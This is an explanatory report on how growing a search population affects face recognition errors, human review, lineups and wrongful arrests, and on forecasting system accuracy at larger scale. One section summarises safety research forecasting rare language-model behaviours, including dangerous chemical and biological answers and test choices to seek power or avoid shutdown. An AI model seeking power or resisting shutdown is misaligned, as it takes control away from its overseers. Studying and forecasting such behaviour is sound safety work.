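Police who search very large galleries usually defend this by saying that a match is only a lead and that a person decides what to do with it. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, for example, tells officers that a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest. As in Britain, an examiner and a detective are supposed to check the match, and a witness may also view a photo lineup. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents American police chiefs, calls the examiner's review "arguably the most important" step.

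How a larger gallery affects human review depends on how the operator uses the scores. With a fixed threshold, searching a gallery ten times larger returns about ten times as many false matches, but each one resembles its probe about as much as before. If reviewers still reject 90% of them, an increase from 100 false matches to 1,000 raises the number that get through from 10 to 100.

If the operator raises the threshold to hold the FPIR steady, or uses a candidate list without a threshold, the number of wrong candidates hardly changes. But they look more like the person in the probe, because the best wrong score rises with gallery size. Raising the threshold therefore gives reviewers fewer cases to check than keeping it fixed would, but the cases are harder. If reviewers then reject only 80% of the wrong candidates, 20 in every 100 get through instead of 10.

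### Examiners and candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this kind of review at the Australian Passport Office. An older version of the software used in Britain's Police National Database searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide the applicant was absent.

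Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work scored 48.1%, and 48 untrained people scored 47.6%. Anyone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Scores varied widely among both the officers and the untrained people, and officers with more years in the job did no better. The specialists did better because they chose the wrong person less often. They missed true matches about as often as everyone else.

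White and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the size of the database. In an older study, people had picked the ten faces on each list from much smaller collections, and participants made errors only 30% of the time. The passport photographs were also taken up to ten years apart, but ageing cannot explain the many errors on lists that did not include the applicant.

Participants also did slightly better with non-white applicants than with white ones, the reverse of the usual result in such studies. The researchers suggest that the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. They did not vary the size of the database, so this explanation is untested.

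Better algorithms can also make the reviewer's job harder. When the right person isn't in the gallery, a better algorithm can only return closer lookalikes. Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms in 2024. With the newer ones, people found the right person less often and were worse at recognising that the person was absent, according to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. This doesn't make the older algorithms better overall, because newer ones put the right person on the list more often.

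The length of the list also matters. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches than shorter lists, among both experienced and inexperienced reviewers. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who searched the list without finding a match tended to guess. A shorter list would prevent some of these errors but would also leave out any true match that ranked lower.

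### Conditions in which people do better

Trained examiners perform much better when they compare a single pair of photographs. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a 2018 test in which professionals made errors on fewer than 10% of pairs and students on more than 30%. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's produced perfect accuracy. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that examiners and professional teams also outperformed untrained people when one of the two faces wore a mask. These tests did not present examiners with a list of lookalikes from a large gallery, so their low error rates may not carry over to police searches.

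Showing people an algorithm's decision works less well than combining separate judgements. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave participants the decisions of a simulated face matcher. They improved but never did as well as the matcher alone. Even when the matcher erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly, participants often failed to correct it, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the algorithm when they are in a hurry.

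An agency can have two people judge a candidate separately, before either sees the score or the other's answer. White and colleagues also recommend choosing reviewers by testing them, since individuals differ widely in ability. They suggest inserting known matches into real lists to measure how often staff miss them. To measure false matches, an agency could also insert searches for people it knows are not in the gallery.

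According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, many agencies do not require the people who use facial recognition software to have any training in face recognition.

### The lineup experiment

A photo lineup normally shows a witness one suspect and five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six. But if police found the suspect by using software to search for the face most like the culprit's, the lineup tests much the same thing, and the witness may pick an innocent suspect because of the same resemblance.

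Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger gallery makes this mistake more likely, using 104 students and police mugshots of adult Black men. Each student first studied a photograph of a "culprit", then sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a short break, the student viewed six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Every student did this for six culprits.

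Some lineups contained the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with an innocent "suspect", the man whose photograph the ArcFace software ranked as most similar to the culprit's in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All lineups for a given culprit used the same five fillers.

In the table, similarity is the average score the software gave when comparing the culprit's photograph with the innocent suspect's. Confidence is the average rating out of ten that students gave when they picked anyone.

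| Suspect in the lineup | Similarity | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | – | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Innocent, from 500 images | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Innocent, from 5,000 images | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Innocent, from 24,000 images | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

With the largest gallery, students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often as with either smaller gallery, and correctly rejected the whole lineup far less often. These results hardly changed when the researchers left out lineups in which a student had switched from one photograph to another.

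A witness's pick from such a lineup is weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose one in five suspects police find through face searches is the culprit, and witnesses behave like these students. A suspect picked by a witness is then about 63% likely to be guilty if the innocent lookalikes come from the gallery of 500, but only about 40% likely if they come from the gallery of 24,000.

The effect on confidence is less clear. Students were significantly more confident in their picks with the largest gallery than with the gallery of 5,000, but not significantly more confident than with the gallery of 500. These ratings also include picks of fillers, so they do not measure confidence in picks of the innocent suspect alone. Students who picked nobody were about equally confident in all the lineups.

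The experiment also can't show that gallery size caused the whole rise in mistaken picks. Picks of the innocent suspect and similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two smaller galleries, although one was ten times as large as the other. The largest gallery came from a later release of the mugshot collection. Average similarity rose by 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold, then by 0.16 when it grew only about fivefold, so the change of release may have contributed. For instance, if the later release listed a man under two identities, some of the "innocent" suspects could have been the culprit himself. The researchers cleaned both releases in similar ways, but they may have missed some of these records.

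The students also saw lineups from the largest gallery only in the study's second phase, after the researchers had replaced two of the culprits. The new men may have been harder to remember, which could explain why students picked fillers more often too, though this increase may be due to chance. Counting only the lineups in which a student picked somebody reduces the problem. The innocent suspect received about 20% of these picks with each of the smaller galleries and 32% with the largest, compared with the 17% expected from random choice. This still suggests that the closer lookalike drew more picks, but the result for the largest gallery rests on 21 picks of the innocent suspect in 104 lineups.

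Unlike real witnesses, the students in the experiment had spent several minutes studying photographs. The experiment used only eight culprits, all from one demographic group, and did not test whether police could protect an innocent suspect by choosing fillers who looked more like the culprit. It also put the software's top candidate straight into the lineup, whereas police normally have an examiner choose from a list. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an examiner would remove the effect, because all the top candidates look more like the probe when the gallery is larger.

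### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the Robert Williams case, police had a surveillance image from a Detroit shop. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), part of Williams's lawsuit, describes it as grainy and badly lit, with the suspect looking away from the camera. Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest gallery in the lineup experiment. The search returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth, Williams. Police then put an outdated driving licence photograph of him in a lineup, and a witness picked it.

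A lineup also contributed to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman whom Detroit police wrongly linked to a carjacking. The search returned an old booking photograph. Police used an old licence photograph in the lineup, although a newer one existed. The victim picked Woodruff but had not described the culprit as pregnant. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, finding that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). Detroit has since changed how it uses face recognition.

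A detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect, allegedly from a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated a match only as a lead.

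The two rulings suggest that a mistaken witness can make an arrest easier to defend in court. In Woodruff's case, the police could cite the victim's identification as well as the software's match. But if the victim was responding to the same resemblance as the software, the identification added less evidence than it seemed to.

Other cases reported in 2026 involve evidence that police allegedly ignored or never sought:

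- Robert Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from the Jacksonville Beach restaurant where someone had tried to lure a child. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the warrant application omitted the poor quality of the probe and licence plate records showing that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area.
- Police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother named Lipps to a crime through a face match. Lipps spent about six months in jail and is suing for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.
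- Deputies in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested a supermarket assistant manager at work and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that the man was innocent and that the case cost him $45,000.

Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* reports that, by the ACLU's count, Dillon was at least the fifteenth person in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search. Argueta and colleagues name nine people, including Dillon, Williams and Woodruff, whose wrongful arrests involved a witness's mistaken pick from a lineup. These counts cover only the cases that became public, and nobody knows how many searches produced them, so they do not give an error rate.

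A policy of treating matches only as leads cannot protect anyone if officers ignore it. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers often arrested the most likely match without investigating first. British inspectors found similar lapses.

### Indiana's rule on lineups

Indiana has turned part of the "only a lead" policy into law. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) bars police who use face recognition to identify a suspect from conducting a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

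The rule addresses the weakness that the lineup experiment exposed. An innocent lookalike from another city is unlikely to have a bank card record placing them in the shop at the time of the theft, however closely they resemble the thief. Such a record is therefore a check that doesn't depend on resemblance. The American Psychological Association's guidelines similarly recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting them in any lineup.

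The same law requires police to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup and to record how confident a witness is when picking someone, according to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*. Fillers must fit the witness's description, and the suspect must not stand out. These rules help with lineups in general, but many people who fit a description such as "a man of about 30 with short hair" look much less like the culprit than a search's top candidate does.

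Under the Indiana Code (2026), if police break the rules, the defence can use that in court to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. But the provision on face recognition doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be. If police relied on the suspect's height and build, they would again be relying on appearance. In their 2026 session, Florida legislators considered a bill that would also have limited face recognition in lineups and required an evidence-based reason for including a suspect, according to LobbyTools' *HB 875 Eyewitness Identification* (2026).

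### How much the size of the gallery contributed

No study has yet shown how much gallery size contributed to any particular wrongful arrest. Williams's case combined an enormous gallery with a poor probe, a long candidate list and an outdated lineup photograph, any of which could have contributed to the mistake. Error rates also depend on image quality, as *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* confirms, so an unusually poor image could have led to a false match even in a much smaller gallery.

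To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same probe through the same software against galleries of several sizes, then have examiners and witnesses judge the results without knowing which gallery they came from. Removing the arrested person from the gallery would not answer the question, because the next lookalike might have been arrested instead. A larger gallery might also have contained the real culprit, who could have ranked first and spared the innocent person.

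## Can a small test predict a large system?

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police software on about 180,000 photographs, but the police search 19 million. Many developers similarly have results from a small population and must predict how the system will do on one ten or a thousand times larger. Two systems that do equally well in a small test can do very differently in a large one, so a prediction made by plotting the small-test results and extending the line can be wrong.

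### A scaling law for identification

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a formula for such forecasts. The formula predicts correctness, the share of people a technique identifies correctly when it searches for each person in the population once. The paper starts with exact matching, such as finding a patient in anonymised hospital records by date of birth and sex. The search always finds a patient whose description is unique. If three patients share a description, it can only pick one at random, so each has a one in three chance of a correct match.

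In the simplest case, all descriptions are equally common. With D possible descriptions and n people, the expected correctness is

κ(n) = (D/n) × (1 − (1 − 1/D)^n)

With 2,150 possible descriptions, the search correctly identifies 98% of people in a group of 100, 80% in a group of 1,000 and 21% in a group of 10,000. Accuracy falls steeply at 10,000 because the search gets one person right per description on average, so it can average at most 2,150 correct identifications.

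Real descriptions are not equally common, so the full formula has two parameters. The first, entropy, measures how much information a description carries on average. In the simple case it is the base-2 logarithm of D, or about 11 bits for 2,150 descriptions. The second, tail complexity, measures how much of the population has rare descriptions. It ranges from −1 when all descriptions are equally common to 1 when the tail of rare ones is very heavy.

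The formula comes from the Pitman–Yor process, a statistical model in which people join the population one at a time. Each newcomer either shares an existing description, most often a common one, or has a new one. With a heavy tail, newcomers keep adding new descriptions, so many people remain unique even in a very large population. The table compares the two extremes, with the entropy chosen so that both give 80% at 1,000 people.

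| People | Equally common descriptions | Very heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 74% |

A developer who tested only on 1,000 people could not tell these techniques apart, so the method needs results for at least two population sizes. The developer finds the entropy and tail complexity that best fit those results, then calculates correctness for the larger population. In Rocher and colleagues' example, a technique that identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000 should identify about 21% of 10,000.

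A face has no fixed description, since two photographs of one person produce different templates. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't guarantee that the same curve will fit machine-learning methods, but they expected it to. For a face search, correctness is the share of mated searches (those where the person is in the database) that rank the right person first.

### How far off the forecasts were

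Rocher and colleagues tested the formula on 476 curves from census records, browser settings, phone data, faces, writing style and other sources. For each curve, they fitted the formula to results from a small part of the population and compared its forecast with the result for the whole population. The table gives the typical forecast error in percentage points, using their figures. "Partial records" means matching on a few items from a long record, such as two of the apps on someone's phone. The random guess is a value picked at random between zero and the correctness in the small test.

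| Growth | Exact matching | Partial records | Machine learning | Random guess, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| Hundredfold | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Thousandfold | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

Simpler curves mostly did worse. One was an exponential decay, which NIST has used to forecast face recognition accuracy. For tenfold growth, its predictions were off by 15.5 points for exact matching and 17.5 for machine learning. Another was a polynomial in the logarithm of population size, a more flexible version of the straight line that Friedman and colleagues found for rank-one identification. Its predictions were off by 14.6 points for exact matching and 26.2 for machine learning.

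For faces, the scaling law's advantage over the polynomial nearly disappears at tenfold growth. Across 26 face recognition methods, the law's predictions were off by 10.8 points and the polynomial's by 11.5. The law was clearly better at hundredfold growth, with an error of 16.4 points against 27.6, but 16 points is too large an error for most decisions about a face search.

The best-known forecast extrapolates much further. Rocher and colleagues fitted the law to results for the older FaceNet network on up to a million faces. They calculated that FaceNet would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a gallery of all 7.53 billion humans, which is about 7,500 times larger than the largest gallery tested. The law's typical error for faces was already 21 percentage points when the gallery grew a thousandfold, so the 62% is little more than an illustration.

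The comparison with other techniques is more useful. With 100 people, FaceNet did about as well as one method that recognises authors by their writing and another that recognises phone users by their contacts. Those two methods get much worse once the population exceeds 100 to 1,000 people, whereas FaceNet's accuracy falls slowly. A developer choosing among them could learn of this difference from a forecast even if the exact percentages were wrong.

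The law cannot forecast a system's performance from a small test in which the system makes almost no errors. Rocher and colleagues excluded every case with correctness above 99% in the small test. In the laboratory's test of the UK police software, the right person came first in 99.9% of mated searches, so that test would not have qualified. A tester would first need galleries large enough, or probes poor enough, for errors to appear.

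### When the newcomers are different

The law assumes that newcomers come from the same distribution as the people already in the population, so it accounts for growth in size but not in diversity. Rocher and colleagues say on their project page that many techniques do worse in real use because populations there are larger and more diverse.

Suppose a town's anonymised records give each person's date of birth and sex, and births are spread evenly over 80 years. That makes 58,400 equally common descriptions, so correctness is 99% for 1,000 people, and the formula gives 92% for 10,000. But if the 9,000 newcomers are students all born in the same four years, they share only 2,920 descriptions, and correctness falls to 37%. Nearly all of the loss is among the students, and the search identifies 31% of them. About 95% of the original residents were born in other years, and the search still identifies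 99% of that group.

If a police force instead adds people who look very different from those already in its gallery, errors in the searches it already runs will increase less than the law predicts. The law has no term for the gallery's composition, so it cannot distinguish these two expansions.

The law also covers only searches for people who are in the population. If correctness is 90% but half of all searches are for people who are not enrolled, only 45% of the rank-one candidates are the right person. The law does not predict how often a threshold would remove the wrong candidates. Forecasting the FPIR requires non-mated searches and a separate calculation, such as N × FMR where that rule holds.

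Finally, the forecast is an average. Rocher and colleagues warn that a system with 99% correctness could still misidentify the same group of people repeatedly. The average is also limited as a measure of privacy, because an attacker with a correctness of 5% can still identify some people in an anonymised dataset. A low forecast therefore does not prove that publishing the dataset is safe, but a high forecast is enough to show a risk if its assumptions are reasonable.

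### Testing a recommender against a sample

Researchers often shrink the population when they test recommender systems. To test a film recommender, they hide a film that a user has watched and check how highly the system ranks it. Ranking the whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many studies rank the hidden film against only about 100 random others. Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that this sampling can make the worst system look like the best.

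Suppose the hidden film ranks 100th out of 10,000. Of the other 9,999 films, 99 rank above it, so a random film has about a 1% chance of doing so. In a sample of 100, about one film ranks above it on average:

expected position = 1 + 100 × 99/9,999 = 1.99

The hidden film therefore ranks near second, and ranks first in about 37% of samples. It is almost certain to be in the sample's top ten, even though a user who sees ten recommendations would never see it.

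A small sample can fail to show which system is better, because it can raise some systems' scores more than others'. Krichene and Rendle give an example of this, in which three imaginary recommenders each rank one hidden item per user for five users, first among all 10,000 items and then against 99 random ones.

| Recommender | True positions | In the true top ten | In the sample's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
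| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 4,482, 8,437, 9,266 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 20% | 57% |

Only C shows a user the right item, but A looks far better in the sample. Most random items are easy to outrank, so a small sample favors a system that never ranks the right item very badly. Users need the right item to outrank its closest competitors, and the sample contains hardly any of those.

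The same thing happened with real data. Krichene and Rendle tested three common algorithms on film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. The algorithm that was worst at placing the hidden film in the top ten among all films scored best when the hidden film was ranked against only 100 sampled films. Repeating the test with new samples gave nearly the same result, so a researcher could easily have mistaken this consistency for accuracy.

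One remedy is to convert the position in the sample into an estimate of the true position. If r̃ is the position among the right item and m random ones, and the catalogue has n items, the estimate is

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

Second place against 100 sampled films then becomes about 101st out of 10,000, which is nearly right for the earlier example. But a film that comes first in the sample is estimated to be first overall, so it counts as a top-ten recommendation even when it isn't one. More elaborate corrections reduce such errors but make the results more variable. In the MovieLens test, uncorrected scores put two of the algorithms in the right order only with more than 1,000 sampled films, about a third of the catalogue. With one of the corrections, fewer than 60 were enough. Krichene and Rendle still advise avoiding sampling whenever possible.

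Later studies mostly agree. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) extended the comparison to newer neural models and five datasets, and found that sampled and full rankings do not consistently match. Sampling popular items makes the test harder, but according to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), it still does not recover the true position.

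In *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, Yu and Ha (2026) studied models that predict which item a user will choose next. On three of four datasets, at least two of the six models changed places in the order of performance when tested on the full catalogue instead of samples of 20 items. An unlucky sample can't explain this, because they calculated the average result over all possible samples of 20. On the Wikipedia data, a component that counts a user's earlier choices of the same item made no clear difference with 20 sampled items, but made the model worse with the full catalogue.

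Yu and Ha also explain why a cleverly chosen sample can mislead. If all the wrong items come from the user's history, a model can find the new choice by picking the only item missing from that history. The model then scores well without predicting the user's taste.

Ranking the full catalogue also has a problem, because the test counts every item a user has not chosen as wrong, even if the user would like it. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a study by Cañamares and Castells suggests that the most informative test may lie between ranking only items with known ratings and ranking everything. This is hard to check because nobody has complete data on what users would like, so Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) used simulated data in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*.

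Researchers also still use sampling because a commercial catalogue can hold tens of millions of items, and scoring them all takes a lot of computation. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) therefore proposes further corrections. In 2026, *REPREC* still tested its recommender against 200 sampled items per user, half of them chosen by popularity.

### Estimating search quality from part of a corpus

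Search researchers can shrink a corpus while keeping the wrong documents that are most easily mistaken for right ones. In the TREC evaluations, many teams run their search engines on the same corpus, and assessors judge the top results. In *Corpus Subsampling*, Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) keep the top 100 results of every engine for every query and discard the rest. A new engine then searches only this subset, which includes the wrong documents that earlier engines ranked highly.

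They tested the method on nine TREC tasks with corpora of between half a million and a billion documents. The subset for the largest corpus had about 77,000 documents. To imitate a new engine, they left out one team's results when building the subset, then compared that team's scores on the subset and the full corpus. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of an engine's first ten results. Once the new engine's results had been judged for relevance, the typical error was between 0.006 and 0.03.

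Filling the subset with random documents worked much worse. One existing method, which keeps relevant documents and adds random ones up to a set size, overstated the score by up to 0.53. A random document from the billion-document corpus has only about a one in 100,000 chance of being one that the teams' engines ranked near the top, so adding a few thousand barely makes the search harder.

Fröbe and colleagues also checked whether the subsets rank new engines in the right order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a random order. With relevance judgments for the new results, the top-100 subsets scored between 0.83 and 0.99, and the subsets with random documents between 0.28 and 0.50. Without those judgments, one of the full corpora scored only 0.30, because the test treated every unjudged document as irrelevant. Missing judgments can therefore distort the ranking more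 than shrinking the corpus does.

The method estimates average scores better than it predicts individual result lists. On the billion-document corpus, lists from the top-100 subset had a similarity of only 0.48 to 0.66 (1 means identical) with lists from a top-1,000 subset. To find out whether a particular question will return a particular document, a tester still has to search the full corpus.

The method also differs from the scaling law as a forecast, because it works only after somebody has searched the full corpus with many engines and paid assessors to judge the results. Testing another engine on that corpus is then cheap. A company with 10,000 documents cannot use the method to predict what will happen when it has a million, because the future distractors are not yet in the corpus.

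Evidence is mixed on whether systems keep the same ranking as the corpus grows. *BrowseComp-Plus* says it expanded its corpus tenfold, but the sizes it reports, about 100,000 and 9,771,311 documents, differ by a factor of nearly 100. Individual scores changed, but the researchers drew the same conclusions about which systems were better. In Reimers and Gurevych's test, however, one dense retriever lost its lead over keyword search as the index grew. A small lead in a small corpus is therefore weak evidence that the same system will lead in a large one.

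### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A chatbot can fail in a similar way even if it has no stored population to search. If a harmful answer appears once in 50,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably miss it. OpenAI's published figures on distressed users describe conversations that had already taken place, but a developer would like a forecast before release.

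In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer would, because a query that produced no harmful answer in the test may still have a 1% chance of producing one. They can estimate the probability by repeating the query many times, or sometimes by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

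The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that, in many cases, the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. If p(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ c × n^(−b)

The ten highest values supply the constants c and b. Suppose that −ln p halves each time n grows tenfold, as in this invented example:

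| One query in | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have only about a 6% chance of containing a harmful answer. If the pattern continued, 100,000 queries would produce about six harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the pattern to a small set of queries and forecast the highest probability in a larger set. When the number of queries grew from 900 to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly.

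A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest, was worse. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The gap was larger in forecasts of how often a query would exceed a fixed probability, where the extreme-value method was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the simpler one by a factor of thousands.

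Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers searched at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries for a keyword from the dangerous instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the keyword appearing for any query were off by about 17 percentage points on average, but correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

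The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using instructions to the model instead of queries. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the model likely to choose the harmful action. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

Like the scaling law, the method assumes that the larger population resembles the smaller one. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users bring new kinds of questions, or when attackers adapt after earlier attempts fail. Their forecasts covered growth of at most a thousandfold, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many queries as a test contains. They think the pattern would extend that far but lacked the resources to check.

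### Which forecasts are usable

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. An error of ten percentage points hardly matters when one identification technique is forecast to fall to 21% and another to 74%, but it makes the forecast useless for choosing between two face algorithms forecast to reach 95% and 97%. A developer can therefore use the scaling law to rule out techniques whose performance will fall sharply in a population about ten times larger, provided that the mix of people stays the same and the small tests already contain some errors. If the population will grow a hundredfold or more, the developer should treat the forecast as a reason to run a larger test.

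Testing recommenders on a random sample of items is a poor way to choose between them when the top of the list matters most, even if the scores are corrected for the sampling. Ranking the full catalogue for fewer users is usually a better way to save computation, because it makes the result noisier without favouring one system. For a new search engine on an existing corpus, a subset built from other engines' top results is good enough to compare average quality, provided somebody judges the new engine's results.

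Forecasts of rare chatbot behaviour are accurate enough to show which risks need more testing before release, but not to rule out a harmful answer or guarantee how many users will see one. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on real queries after release, which would mean extrapolating less far and would reveal some changes in what users ask.

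## How an evaluation should be redone when the population changes

An operator that wants to enlarge a system's population can retest the system first, or forecast the new error rates and monitor the actual ones. It can also cap the population at the tested size and require a new justification for exceeding it.

Retesting gives the best evidence because it captures effects that no formula includes, but it is difficult. Testers need thousands of searches with known answers, and they need the new entries before anyone has approved adding them. Copying millions of driving licence photographs into a test system intrudes on the privacy of the people in them, even if the expansion is never approved. Testers also can't repeat the test every time a gallery grows, so somebody has to decide how much growth requires a new one.

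Forecasting and monitoring require far fewer resources, but forecasts of face recognition accuracy after tenfold growth have typically been off by about ten percentage points. Monitoring detects an error only after it has affected somebody, and it detects false matches much better than missed matches.

A cap on gallery size limits how far a gallery can grow through small additions. An agency that enlarges its gallery by 10% at a time, and considers each addition too small to test, will have ten times as many entries after about 25 additions. A cap also gives the agency a reason to delete images it should not hold. However, it keeps out images that would have been correct matches as well as images of strangers. A single total doesn't limit changes in the gallery's composition, so a cap for each group works better.

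How an evaluation is redone should depend on whether anyone can undo an error. A company that adds manuals to its chatbot can monitor the answers and remove the manuals if the answers get worse. Police who search a database of photographs cannot undo an arrest, so they have good reason to treat the largest database they have tested as a cap and to retest before raising it. They would still need a forecast to decide whether a larger database is worth testing. They would also need to monitor results, because the photographs used in practice are often worse than those in the test.

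### From one million faces to ten million

Suppose a police agency searches a million custody photographs and wants to add nine million driving licence photographs. Its policy allows an FPIR of at most 1% for either sex. The figures below are invented and based on the assumptions that the software compares the probe with each entry separately and that false matches occur only between people of the same sex.

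The agency first records what will change. The custody gallery holds 800,000 men and 200,000 women. Adding 9 million licence photographs, half of men and half of women, would bring it to 5.3 million men and 4.7 million women. The total would grow tenfold, but the number of men would grow less than sevenfold and the number of women more than 23-fold. A real record would also cover age and ethnicity.

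The new evaluation should also account for the age of the photographs. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) requires the time between the stored image and the image compared with it to match the intended use. If licence photographs can be ten years old, a test with portraits taken last month would underestimate how often the system fails to recognise someone.

Next, the agency measures the FPIR at several gallery sizes without changing the threshold. It draws random samples from the planned gallery so that the composition stays the same while the size changes.

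| Gallery | FPIR for men | FPIR for women |
|---|---|---|
| Current, 1 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Planned composition, 1 million | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Planned composition, 3 million | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Planned composition, 10 million | 5.2% | 17.1% |

In this example, the software is four times as likely to falsely match two different women as two different men. The current gallery gives men and women the same FPIR only because it holds few women, so an agency that tested only that gallery would conclude that its system treated the sexes equally. The first two rows show the effect of composition alone, and the last three show the effect of size.

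A plot of these results would show whether the FPIR grows in proportion to the gallery, levels off or stays constant. ISO/IEC print such curves for one face recognition system, measured with galleries of 16,000 to 691,282 people, and find that the binomial formula holds approximately for that system. The grouped formula can give a first estimate for a planned gallery, but it fails for algorithms that adjust scores to the gallery, so the agency still needs to run the searches.

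Non-mated searches, which look for people who aren't in the gallery, are hard to arrange when the gallery holds most adults in the area. Testers can recruit volunteers and remove their entries, but they have to find every entry, including any under another name. ISO/IEC warn that mistakes in collecting the data can easily outnumber the system's own errors, so testers should check the apparent false matches by hand.

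The agency then resets the threshold to bring the FPIR for women down to 1%, which requires cutting the false match rate to about one-nineteenth of its previous value. The same threshold applies to men, so their FPIR falls to about 0.3%. ISO/IEC's *Design, development, use and maintenance of biometric identification systems* (2025) describes a similar choice, in which the owner sets the threshold based on the group with the most false positives and expects a lower rate overall.

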